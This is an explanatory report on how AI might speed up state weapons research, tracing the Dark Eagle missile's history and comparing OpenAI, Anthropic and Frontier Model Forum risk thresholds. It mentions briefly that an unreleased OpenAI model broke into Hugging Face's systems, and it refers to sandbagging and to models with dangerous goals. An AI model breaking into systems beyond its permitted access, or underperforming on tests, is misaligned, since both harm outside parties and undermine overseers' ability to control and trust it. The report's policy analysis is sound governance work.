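# AI acceleration of state military research and the limits of dangerous-capability assessment

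## Military research and the meaning of a dangerous capability

States use military research and development to turn scientific knowledge into weapons and other equipment. AI models can now do some of that work, such as writing the software that steers a drone. Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced models have published policies on the severe dangers they test for. Much of the testing concerns amateurs and small groups, such as whether a model would help them make a biological weapon. The companies have seldom tested whether their models would speed up work at government weapons laboratories. What such a test would have to measure depends on what these laboratories do and how much of a weapon's history happens outside them.

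### One missile, from laboratory to battery

The US Army's Dark Eagle missile, a boost-glide weapon, has an unusually public history. A rocket accelerates an unpowered glide body to more than five times the speed of sound, and the glide body then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere towards a target. The missile's reported range is 1,725 miles.

Weapons programmes depend on basic research, which the Pentagon defines as study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research, the next category, addresses a recognised military need but does not extend to designing a particular system. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) reproduces the official definitions, though real projects straddle the categories. Dark Eagle's origins can be traced to roughly the applied research stage. Sandia National Laboratories,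 a US government laboratory founded to work on nuclear weapons, used older studies of re-entry (bringing objects back through the atmosphere at great speed) to build an experimental winged vehicle called SWERVE. The project started in the 1970s and ended with a successful flight in 1985 (Leuenberger, 2019, *Hypersonics Overview*). It was the first demonstration of a controlled boost-glide system, according to *Progress at Sandia for the DoD Common Hypersonic Boost Glide Vehicle* (Burns, Helmich and McEntire, 2020).

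Design and prototyping took much of the following decades. In November 2011 Sandia flew a new glide vehicle and booster for the Army. Leuenberger estimated that this took up to 200 employees about four years, or at most about 800 person-years for one test flight. The team was also building on work up to 35 years old. More flights followed in 2017 and 2020. For the 2020 flight, Sandia staff designed and built the vehicle, simulated its behaviour, tested components on the ground and supported the launch, according to *Sandia supports hypersonic flight test* in Sandia Lab News. By then the Pentagon had adopted Sandia's design as the shared Army and Navy glide body, and Sandia was giving design information to the companies that would manufacture it.

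Early tests of the complete weapon went badly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026). The Army had planned three flight tests before fielding a first battery in fiscal year 2023. In October 2021 the booster failed, so the glide body could not deploy. A test of the whole missile failed in June 2022, and pre-flight checks stopped two more launches in 2023. A missile first flew the full course in June 2024, traveling more than 2,000 miles from Hawaii to the Marshall Islands. A launch from the Army's own trailer-mounted launcher succeeded that December.

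The Army began buying and fielding the Dark Eagle missile before testing had ended. Defense News (2025) reported that the unit assigned to operate it had received all its equipment except the live rounds in 2021. The Army's fiscal 2027 budget request included $446.6 million to continue research and testing on the missile and $301.8 million to buy it. In November 2026, according to the Forces News article *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*, the general in charge declared the first battery "fully fielded", three years late. Before the battery was complete, the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, wrote in *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* that it lacked the data to judge the system's effectiveness in combat and did not expect to have enough until operational tests finished in early 2027.

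Government agencies differ on how much of this counts as research and development. The Pentagon has a single budget heading for research, development, test and evaluation, which covers everything from basic research through prototypes and testing to upgrades of weapons already in service. Buying the weapons falls under procurement. Funding under the research heading was $143.7 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Basic research, applied research and early technology development together took about 13 per cent of it. The largest share, 37 per cent, went on upgrades to systems already in the field or cleared for full production. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics classifies those upgrades as "Not R&D" in its chart of *Department of Defense research, development, test, and evaluation categorization*, and Sargent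 notes that the White House budget office has stopped counting them too.

An engineer who rewrites the guidance software of a missile already in service may not be doing R&D by the civilian definition, even though the work falls in the largest category of the Pentagon's research budget. The Pentagon's wider definition is more useful for examining what AI changes. *Military research acceleration* means a reduction in the time or cost a state needs to discover, design, engineer and test military technology, including improvements to existing weapons. It excludes manufacturing and deployment, which lead to *fielded capability*, meaning weapons in service in useful numbers, with trained crews, supplies and tactics.

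### The vocabulary of AI safety testing

AI developers built their dangerous-capability tests around users such as a student with a biology degree who asks a chatbot for help making a dangerous pathogen, rather than around state military researchers.

A *threat model* describes who might cause harm with an AI model, by what steps, and how severe the harm would be. In one example, a student follows a model's advice, grows a known pathogen and releases it in a city. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, traced threat modeling to cybersecurity and national security. Analysts can begin with a catastrophe and ask how AI might have contributed, or begin with what a model can do and ask where that could lead. The Forum recommends doing both.

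*Uplift* is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than without it. If a student would have got as far with a search engine and a university library, the uplift is zero, even if the conversation with the model looks alarming.

A *frontier safety framework*, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. The evaluation group METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve developers with such a policy in December 2025. Most of these policies contain *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds applies when a model gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI counts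 anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, while Anthropic, in the version of its policy that METR compared, gave the example of people with undergraduate science degrees, and both descriptions fit the student almost exactly.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model has reached such a level. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the question plainly in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*: what can a model enable a particular actor to accomplish? In a simple trial, one group of novices plans a task with the model, another group plans it without, and experts compare the results. The term "dangerous-capability evaluation" appears in an influential early paper by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which lists "weapons design" among dangerous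 skills, alongside deception and cyber offence, in wording that does not limit the concern to amateurs.

Governments also evaluate advanced AI models through *testing institutes*, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Three questions about AI and weapons

Discussions of "AI and weapons" often run together three questions that have different answers.

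One question is whether AI lets new actors, such as a student or a militia that wants its first guided drone, build weapons that others already have. The effect on people with little training is usually called *novice uplift*. Developers have concentrated on this question. The Frontier Model Forum says that for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they focus particularly on cases where a less-resourced actor would gain a capability that only a few well-resourced actors had before.

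Another question is whether AI lets existing military powers work faster. The dispute over missing tests is about this question. Suppose a state laboratory has 500 engineers improving a missile. It already has the expertise, money and test range, and will improve the missile with or without AI. A model might change when the work is finished, what it costs and perhaps how good the result is. This is *state-level uplift*, meaning uplift to a government programme that already has experts, money and facilities. The laboratory is hypothetical, but its size is plausible, since Sandia put up to 200 people on a single test flight. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), lists when and how AI will speed up science and technology with significant military uses as one of the main technical uncertainties that AI developers should help to resolve.

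AI can also run inside the weapon itself, as in a drone that picks out a vehicle and steers into it with no human at the controls. Most of the public argument about "killer robots" concerns this use. Tests exist in this area too. For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, the testing company Andon tried 15 models from three developers on drone-piloting tasks and found that newer models got steadily further.

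The second and third of these can each occur without the other. Leuenberger lists "extremely time consuming" calculations among the engineering difficulties of hypersonic flight. A model that shortened those calculations would speed up a programme like Dark Eagle without putting any AI in the missile. An army could also buy AI-equipped drones that human engineers designed at the ordinary pace. Pruet and colleagues draw a similar distinction, setting aside narrow uses such as late-phase targeting to concentrate on general models that can reason and plan, though they add that the boundary is blurring.

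New actors can be hard to tell from established powers in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed attempts to use its models to work on software for conventional weapons. The New York Times counted three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic did not name the parties, and the same request for guidance code could come from a workshop that has never built a missile or from an engineer at an established arms maker.

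### Why one test cannot serve both

The first difficulty is defining success. For the student, the natural measure is the chance of succeeding at all. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 1 in 100 without a model and 5 in 100 with one. The uplift is four percentage points, which is a large increase given that the harm could be enormous.

The laboratory's engineers have improved missiles before, and their chance of delivering this improvement is, say, 95 in 100 with or without the model. The same measure therefore gives an uplift of zero, even if the model cuts the work from four years to two. The more relevant measure for the laboratory is the ratio of the two schedules, *T* without the model divided by *T* with it, which is 2 in this example. This ratio would not help much with the student, because someone who never finishes has no finishing time to compare.

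The tests also differ in content. An examiner worried about the student can ask about known weapons, because experts already know the correct answers. A model's clear explanation of a standard laboratory technique may help the student but only repeat what the 500 engineers learned years ago. The engineers' hard problems often have no known answers. For example, they find out whether a new heat shield works by heating it and eventually flying it.

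State-level uplift is also hard to measure with a control group. In a study of novices, researchers can recruit a few dozen people, give half of them a model and compare the two groups within weeks. Repeating that design for Sandia's 2011 flight would have required two teams of up to 200 specialists, with equal access to secret data and test ranges, for four years. Nobody is likely to fund that, so any realistic estimate has to be based on how long particular engineering tasks take with and without a model, and how much of the whole schedule those tasks make up.

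A test of raw skill, such as writing good guidance software, is worth having, but evaluators can't judge danger from the score alone, even though the model has the same skill whoever uses it. They also need different information about each user. For a small group, they need to know whether guidance software was the only thing it lacked, or whether it also lacks explosives and a workshop. For the laboratory, they need to know how many engineer-hours such software takes and whether the programme was waiting for it. If the programme is waiting for a slot on the test range instead, it gains little from getting the code early.

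Some developers have addressed uplift at or near the state level. One of the Anthropic thresholds that METR quotes concerned "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams, and it mentioned "substantially accelerating existing processes". Meta's policy includes a scenario in which a group with extensive resources speeds up the development of a new biological agent. These examples show that developers can write such thresholds, but both concern weapons of mass destruction. Faster development of a conventional missile like Dark Eagle would have crossed neither, and METR's list of the threat models in all twelve policies does not include conventional weapons.

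This had partly changed by late 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has listed weapons development as a domain of concern since February, and in September the company published simulated weapons-engineering tests in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which it says do not measure uplift directly. The public record includes trials with novices, question sets written with biologists and thresholds tied to the results for the student, and a named concern and some scores on simulated tasks for the laboratory. None of this shows how many months a model would save the 500 engineers, and a government that had measured this would have good reason to keep the number secret.

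## How developers decide which risks to test

A general-purpose model can contribute to more kinds of harm than any company could test for, and developers handle most of them through ordinary usage rules and monitoring. Their frontier safety frameworks add scrutiny for a short list of extreme risks. Nearly every developer's list includes the risk of a model helping a student with a biology degree make a biological weapon, but almost none include the risk of it helping 500 engineers improve a missile. The way developers choose which risks to list explains much of this difference.

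### From possible harms to thresholds

Developers first identify possible risks by imagining catastrophes or by looking at what new models can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they then examine the worrying ones more closely through forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, studies of earlier technologies and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis.

The resulting threat model covers the tasks an attacker would want help with, the abilities a model would need for them, and the other tools the attacker would have to find. For the student, the tasks might include getting materials and working out why a laboratory protocol failed. For the missile laboratory, someone would have to write a similar list, with tasks such as aerodynamic simulation and flight-test analysis, and then explain how the time saved could lead to harm. That explanation would involve many more steps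 than it does for the student, whose finished weapon is itself the danger.

The next consideration is *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people could already do. Estimating it requires a baseline, and in mid-2025 developers used different ones. For its initial assessments, Anthropic compared a model with what was available in 2023. Meta and Microsoft compared it with what was available at the time of assessment, including some other companies' models. A fixed baseline can go out of date, but updating it can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", where each new model adds too little risk to matter but the additions accumulate.

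Risk creep would be a particular problem in measuring military research acceleration. Suppose four successive models each cut the time a laboratory needs for a project by 15 per cent compared with the previous model. Each model would be a modest improvement on its predecessor, but together they would reduce a four-year project to about two years and one month.

Finally, developers set thresholds, usually of two kinds. One marks the ability that could enable extreme harm, and the other determines whether a model with that ability is safe enough, with safeguards in place, to release or train further. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each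 step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. A risk without a threshold can't trigger this process, however good models become at the relevant work.

The Forum lists four features that a risk should have to belong in a framework: the model adds marginal risk, the harm is severe and widespread, there is a credible pathway to it, and it arrives too fast to contain or is hard to reverse. A pathway can be credible even if it is unlikely. On severity, the Forum mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars and, for comparison, cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people. A war between major powers would easily be severe enough.

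The laboratory's work is hard to count as a marginal risk. The Forum's example of marginal risk is low-skilled people gaining the ability to build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before. In this example, the state's existing ability is the baseline and the danger is that other people catch up with it, so further progress by the state itself isn't covered.

The Forum also observes that countries generally agree that these risks are dangers, and that international law sometimes covers them already. Countries do not agree in this way about a faster missile programme. The government paying for it sees it as protection, and a company that called it a dangerous capability would be taking a position on that government's defence policy. The Forum does not discuss conventional weapons research, so this comparison is an inference from its remark.

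### Biology and the untrained user

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, compared the frameworks of the Forum's six members and found slight variations on one threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if, compared with the other resources available to them, it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". The members fully agreed only that measuring uplift for low-skilled actors is important.

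The Forum describes a critical model as one that meaningfully reduces the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled actors need to create a biological threat. A model that let a student do this in six months instead of three years would therefore provide uplift, but the same saving at a state laboratory would not meet the consensus threshold.

The Forum notes that several companies also thought it important to know when a model could help people with doctoral-level training, perhaps in small groups or moderately resourced state programmes, to develop a new or highly dangerous biological weapon. Of the thresholds the Forum reprinted, only Anthropic's explicitly mentioned state programmes.

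The table compares four other members. The thresholds are as of May 2025 and the baselines are from the Forum's survey a month later, so the companies may have changed both since.

| Developer | Who receives the help | Are trained experts covered? | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone without subject expertise | No | Publicly available research and existing tools |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Not specified | Other widely available models, when setting security levels |
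| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skills | Not in the scenarios reprinted | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | Anyone from a low-skilled actor to a doctoral-level expert | Yes, for known and new threats | Current tools and information, including models anyone can download |

Microsoft's policy comes closest to covering the laboratory. Its "medium" level describes a model that gives some assistance to an existing expert developing a known threat. But that level applies only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so helping an expert develop a conventional missile would not count. This comparison omits xAI, which was not a Forum member. METR's survey did include xAI and listed no threat model for conventional weapons.

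### OpenAI's five criteria

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these capabilities at each release the framework covers and prepares safeguards in advance. It can place a risk that does not meet the criteria in a "Research Category", where it works on threat models and tests.

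OpenAI has not published an assessment of state military research against these criteria, but they are worded precisely enough to try one. The risk is that a model helps a government laboratory develop weapons faster, and that this leads to a war that would not otherwise have happened, or to a deadlier one.

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. AI acceleration of state military research meets this criterion. For example, a model might shorten the work on a missile's guidance software, the improved missile might enter service earlier, and the government might then be more willing to fight. Every step is open to doubt, but the criterion requires only an identifiable pathway.

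The measurability criterion is harder to meet. It requires that OpenAI be able to build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for harm. Anthropic's simulated tasks show that a model's skill at weapons engineering can be tested. It is much less clear that the score would track the danger of war, since a weapons programme might be held up by the lack of a test range anyway, or its faster progress might discourage an attack. For now, AI acceleration of state military research probably fails this criterion, though better evidence about how laboratories use models could change that.

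AI acceleration of state military research easily meets OpenAI's criterion for severity. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and the definition contains no exception for war.

Whether the risk is net new depends on how the outcome is described. The outcome must be one that "cannot currently be realized as described" without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. OpenAI adds that the description includes the scale, the actor and the cost. The ability of the United States to fly a boost-glide vehicle is plainly not new, because Sandia flew one decades ago. A test flight after 400 person-years of work might qualify, because Sandia's 2011 flight took up to 800 and nobody could have done it with 400 in 2021. However, the criterion is about outcomes that cause severe harm,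 and states that already had missiles could have fought a terrible war in 2021 at much the same cost. This stricter reading seems more natural, and under it the laboratory's work is not a net new risk.

The last criterion has a similar ambiguity. It requires that severe harm be felt immediately once the outcome occurs, or be inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. If the outcome is a new weapon, rivals usually have some warning. The first Dark Eagle battery was three years late and its failures were public, so other governments had time to prepare countermeasures or propose talks. If the outcome is the war itself, the harm is immediate and the deaths are permanent. A breakthrough in a secret programme would fall between the two, since rivals might learn of it only when the weapon was ready.

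A Tracked Category has to meet all five criteria, so the doubt about measurement is enough to keep state military research out. It would fit better in the Research Categories, which OpenAI created partly for capabilities that need more threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously. The five Research Categories in April 2025 included nuclear and radiological threats and "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on tests. Conventional weapons development was not among them.

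### Where OpenAI already counts speed

OpenAI's framework does include one danger that comes from doing familiar work faster, in OpenAI's own field of AI development. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category because it could lead to a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", a potentially irremediable risk. The worry about weapons laboratories is similar, except that the risk is a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in military capabilities.

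The thresholds for that category are also about speed. A model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career assistant, compared with 2024. One way to reach "Critical" is for a generational improvement in models to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. This is a ratio of 5 on the measure used earlier for the missile laboratory.

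The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found these thresholds odd in ways that would also matter for weapons research. He asked why the baseline was 2024 when other categories use 2021, since an earlier baseline would already have put models very close to the "High" threshold. He would also have expected a percentage speed-up instead of a comparison with an assistant. Because the five-fold test needs several months of data, about three generations of models could pass before anyone knew that the threshold had been crossed. A test based on a weapons programme's actual pace would also detect a speed-up late, and the delay could be much longer because a generation of missiles takes years.

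Cybersecurity is also a partial precedent. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. OpenAI's stated concern is that an increase in existing kinds of attack could upset the balance between offence and defence, even without new attackers. The biological threshold at the same level, by contrast, is explicitly about terrorism by non-state actors.

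The nuclear Research Category covers models that could "significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat while the work remains undetected. A secret state programme would fit that description, but an established nuclear power openly modernising its arsenal probably would not.

So the criteria do not rule out acceleration as such. One practical difference is that OpenAI can compare how long its own researchers took to improve a model in 2024 with how long they take now. It cannot make a similar comparison for a foreign missile laboratory, and perhaps not for an American one either.

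### Why counting new actors gives the state a zero

The effect of concentrating on new actors is easiest to see in a small calculation. Developers rarely publish anything of the kind, and the Forum says that estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative. Suppose that *n* people become able to build a weapon because of a model, that each attempts it with probability *a* in a given year and succeeds with probability *s*, and that a success kills *H* people. The added risk, in expected deaths per year, is

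*n* × *a* × *s* × *H*.

If a model makes 10,000 people newly capable of an attack and one in 100,000 of them tries each year, there will be an attempt every ten years on average. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, there will be a successful attack every 200 years on average, and if each one kills 100,000 people, the added risk is 500 expected deaths a year. A company could reasonably spend a lot of money to prevent that.

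When a state can already build the weapon, the model makes nobody newly capable, so *n* is 0 and the formula gives an added risk of 0, however large *H* is. The result is the same even if the model cuts development time from four years to four weeks, because the formula does not include time.

The formula correctly counts new actors, but it leaves out changes in what existing actors do. Let *N* be the number of actors who were capable before the model arrived, and write *a*₀, *s*₀ and *H*₀ for the old values and *a*₁, *s*₁ and *H*₁ for the new ones. Total risk was *N* × *a*₀*s*₀*H*₀ and becomes (*N* + *n*) × *a*₁*s*₁*H*₁. (This assumes, for simplicity, that old and new actors behave alike.) Subtracting one from the other gives

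change in risk = *n* × *a*₁*s*₁*H*₁ + *N* × (*a*₁*s*₁*H*₁ − *a*₀*s*₀*H*₀).

The first term is the earlier formula. The second is the change in risk from actors who could already build the weapon, which would include any effect of accelerating military research.

For a single state, *N* is 1, an "attempt" is a decision to go to war, and *s* is 1 if every such war is assumed to kill a million people. If faster weapons development raised the yearly chance of war from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent, the second term would be 2,000 expected deaths a year, four times the figure for the novices. If it discouraged a rival and lowered the chance to 0.8 per cent, the term would be minus 2,000.

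These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. For the state, even the sign is uncertain. A trial can give some evidence about novices' chances of success, but no test of a model will measure how it changes the yearly chance of war. That is a serious practical reason to concentrate on the first term, but it doesn't mean the second term is zero.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

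On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Astra was approaching the "Critical" cyber threshold. The rewrite would have been a natural time to reconsider which risks to track.

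In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and deployment, but it named no new area of risk. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

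OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December. It released GPT-6.2 in November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) grouped the capability assessments under the same three headings as the tracked categories of 2025. A day later, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from isolated research environments to protection against misuse after release. OpenAI had changed a good deal about how it contains its models, but the five criteria and the three categories seem to have stayed the same.

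OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) is a separate document that could be mistaken for the rewrite. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, but notes that the older framework's definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the legal one, so the two frameworks can differ in what they cover.

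### Stated reasons and inferred ones

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it wants to track capabilities it can prepare for in advance. The Forum argues that extreme risks need special treatment because a company may have no time to react once harm begins. Neither explanation mentions state weapons laboratories.

OpenAI has sometimes explained why it excludes a risk from its framework. The first version tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour, and the second dropped it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework itself adds that persuasion did not fit the criteria. For nuclear threats, it cites the difficulty of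 handling classified information and the need to consult the US government. It offers no comparable explanation for leaving out conventional weapons research.

Mowshowitz attempted this kind of inference for persuasion. The only technical ground he could find for excluding it was the requirement, which Meta had proposed first, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He granted that it makes sense to leave out harms that society can fix after they start, but argued that persuasion might be impossible to undo in practice because the people affected would have been persuaded not to undo it. Faster weapons research could be hard to reverse for a similar reason, since a government gaining an advantage from it would have little wish to slow down.

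Mowshowitz's broader complaint is that the framework covers only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". The first version of OpenAI's framework treated unknown dangers as their own category. Under the second, the company revises the framework once it knows what those dangers are, which he considers too late. He does not discuss state weapons laboratories, and he was content to see nuclear threats moved to a Research Category, so his review is not an argument for adding military research. His complaint still applies to it, because a harm that develops over years through the decisions of several governments will do badly on criteria that favor a short causal chain and a clean test, even if the harm is very large.

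OpenAI could fairly object to a Tracked Category that has no usable measurement, because testers would have nothing to run. The objection is weaker for a Research Category, whose purpose is to find out whether a measurement is possible.

Other explanations are more speculative. Developers may lack access to the secret data they would need, and OpenAI's remark about classified nuclear information partly supports this. They may also be reluctant to describe their own government customers' work as a danger, though the published criteria contain no evidence either way.

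## Anthropic's weapons-development threshold and the AI-research proxy

Anthropic's written policy goes further than OpenAI's. Since February 2026, its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has included a threshold for AI that speeds up research in fields where rapid progress could upset international security, with weapons development given as one example. But the company has chosen to test for this threshold only in AI research, and it treats the results as an early sign of what models can do in the other fields. If this *AI-research proxy* is sound, models will not dramatically help a missile laboratory before they dramatically help Anthropic's own researchers.

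### How weapons development entered the policy

The AI-research proxy predates the mention of weapons. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's main worry was that AI progress might outrun its ability to assess new dangers. Anthropic added that a model's ability to advance AI development "may also serve as an early warning sign" of automation in other fields. In March 2025 it split the threshold into one for automating entry-level AI research and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

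Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the earlier thresholds with a broader one called "Automated R&D in key domains". A model reaches it when it can do all the work of large, first-rate research teams in certain fields, or "dramatically accelerate" that work. The fields are those where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly disrupt the global balance of power, and Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

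That description closely fits the 500 missile engineers. They are a large expert team, and this wording covers them even though they could already build the missile, because the danger it describes is acceleration. Oddly, the same rewrite dropped the explicit mention of state programmes from the chemical and biological thresholds. The current version instead describes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and help from recent doctoral graduates.

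In the next paragraph, however, Anthropic limits its evaluations to AI research "for now". It reasons that AI research probably suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess than other fields. It adds that faster AI research could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 and kept this limit each time. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was apparently still in force in early December.

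Anthropic does act against conventional weapons development elsewhere, as a form of misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists such development among seven areas in which the company had disrupted malicious users. Anthropic can block those users without knowing how much time a model would save a weapons programme.

### What would count as crossing the threshold

The only working test in Version 3.0 was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. After readers noticed that the wording was ambiguous, Anthropic (2026) explained in its update log for April that it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

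In version 3.4, either of two conditions is enough to meet the threshold. One, the replacement condition, is met when Anthropic's models could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5".

The doubling condition applies when Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise predict. The new rate must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has observed, without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain much of the increase, so that the trend seems likely to reinforce itself.

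AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate more than doubles a year's gains. Anthropic's worked example uses "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If both triple in a normal year, effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years of progress in one year multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. If a normal year multiplies effective scale by *g*, a year at the threshold multiplies it by *g*².

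The July revision addresses a case in which AI tools have made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but progress has also become harder for unrelated reasons, so the overall pace is flat. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it might reasonably expect the flat trend to continue. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

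This is a reasonable rule for spotting a runaway process in AI, but it would be a poor way to measure uplift to a weapons programme. Suppose a new missile usually takes four years to develop, but the next one is so much harder to engineer that it would take six. If a model brings this back down to four, it has saved two years, yet anyone who watched only the pace of the programme would notice nothing unusual.

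A larger problem is that both conditions concern AI research. A model that halved the time needed to design a missile without speeding up AI research would fit the threshold's general description but meet neither condition. Weapons development is part of Anthropic's reason for having the threshold, but under the current policy, no result in weapons development seems able to trigger it.

### Safeguards against top-tier states

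Anthropic attaches two sets of safeguards to the threshold. It plans to put one set in place whatever its competitors do, and it recommends a more demanding set for the whole industry.

Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research projects, which it had launched by April 2026. It plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and systematically examine its models for dangerous behaviour. It also aims to make its in-house testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme.

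Under the industry-wide recommendations, a developer should argue convincingly that its models do not much raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by any user or team, even if backed by "top-tier states". The argument has to cover both people who use the developer's products and people who steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly at "SL4", the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The recommendations also cover malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive.

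Anthropic's existing protections fall well short of this. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard must stop. Its model weights were still secured at that level in August 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

The company also says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. If it had a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. Without such a lead, the commitment is weaker. One critic in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic had presented its earlier policy as unconditional and that the move to conditional commitments was "massive". The research organisation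 GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but noted that Anthropic's new public reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Stronger security would matter most for the missile laboratory if its government had to steal the model. The recommendation covers every user, which would seem to include a government with lawful access, but Anthropic does not explain whether a faster missile programme would count as making catastrophic harm more likely.

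### The February 2026 verdict

The rewritten policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, explains more fully what the company fears from automated research. An authoritarian government might use a growing lead in AI to gain a lead in science and technology, and then "very disruptive, unexpected gains in the power to wage war". Anthropic was also concerned that models with dangerous goals might do the research, and that automated AI research might bring on many other risks at once. It wrote that the value at stake could be a multiple of what any other threat in the report put at risk, although its staff had not agreed on how likely the threat was.

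Even so, Anthropic judged the current risk to be "very low". It believed that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to automating the company's own research. Anthropic used AI research, the field it understood best, as an "early proxy" for other key fields, so it concluded that the model was not close to automating research in those fields either. In 2024 the company had written only that AI research *may* give early warning, but its judgment about every key field now depended on it doing so.

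Some of the tests behind the verdict were no longer very useful. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems on average, so that test could still register improvement. But on one internal set of AI research tasks, the model was at or near the highest measurable result. On another, a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but it scored 0.613.

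That left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence. Anthropic asked them whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the tools around it. According to the report, none thought so. They said the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to weigh competing priorities.

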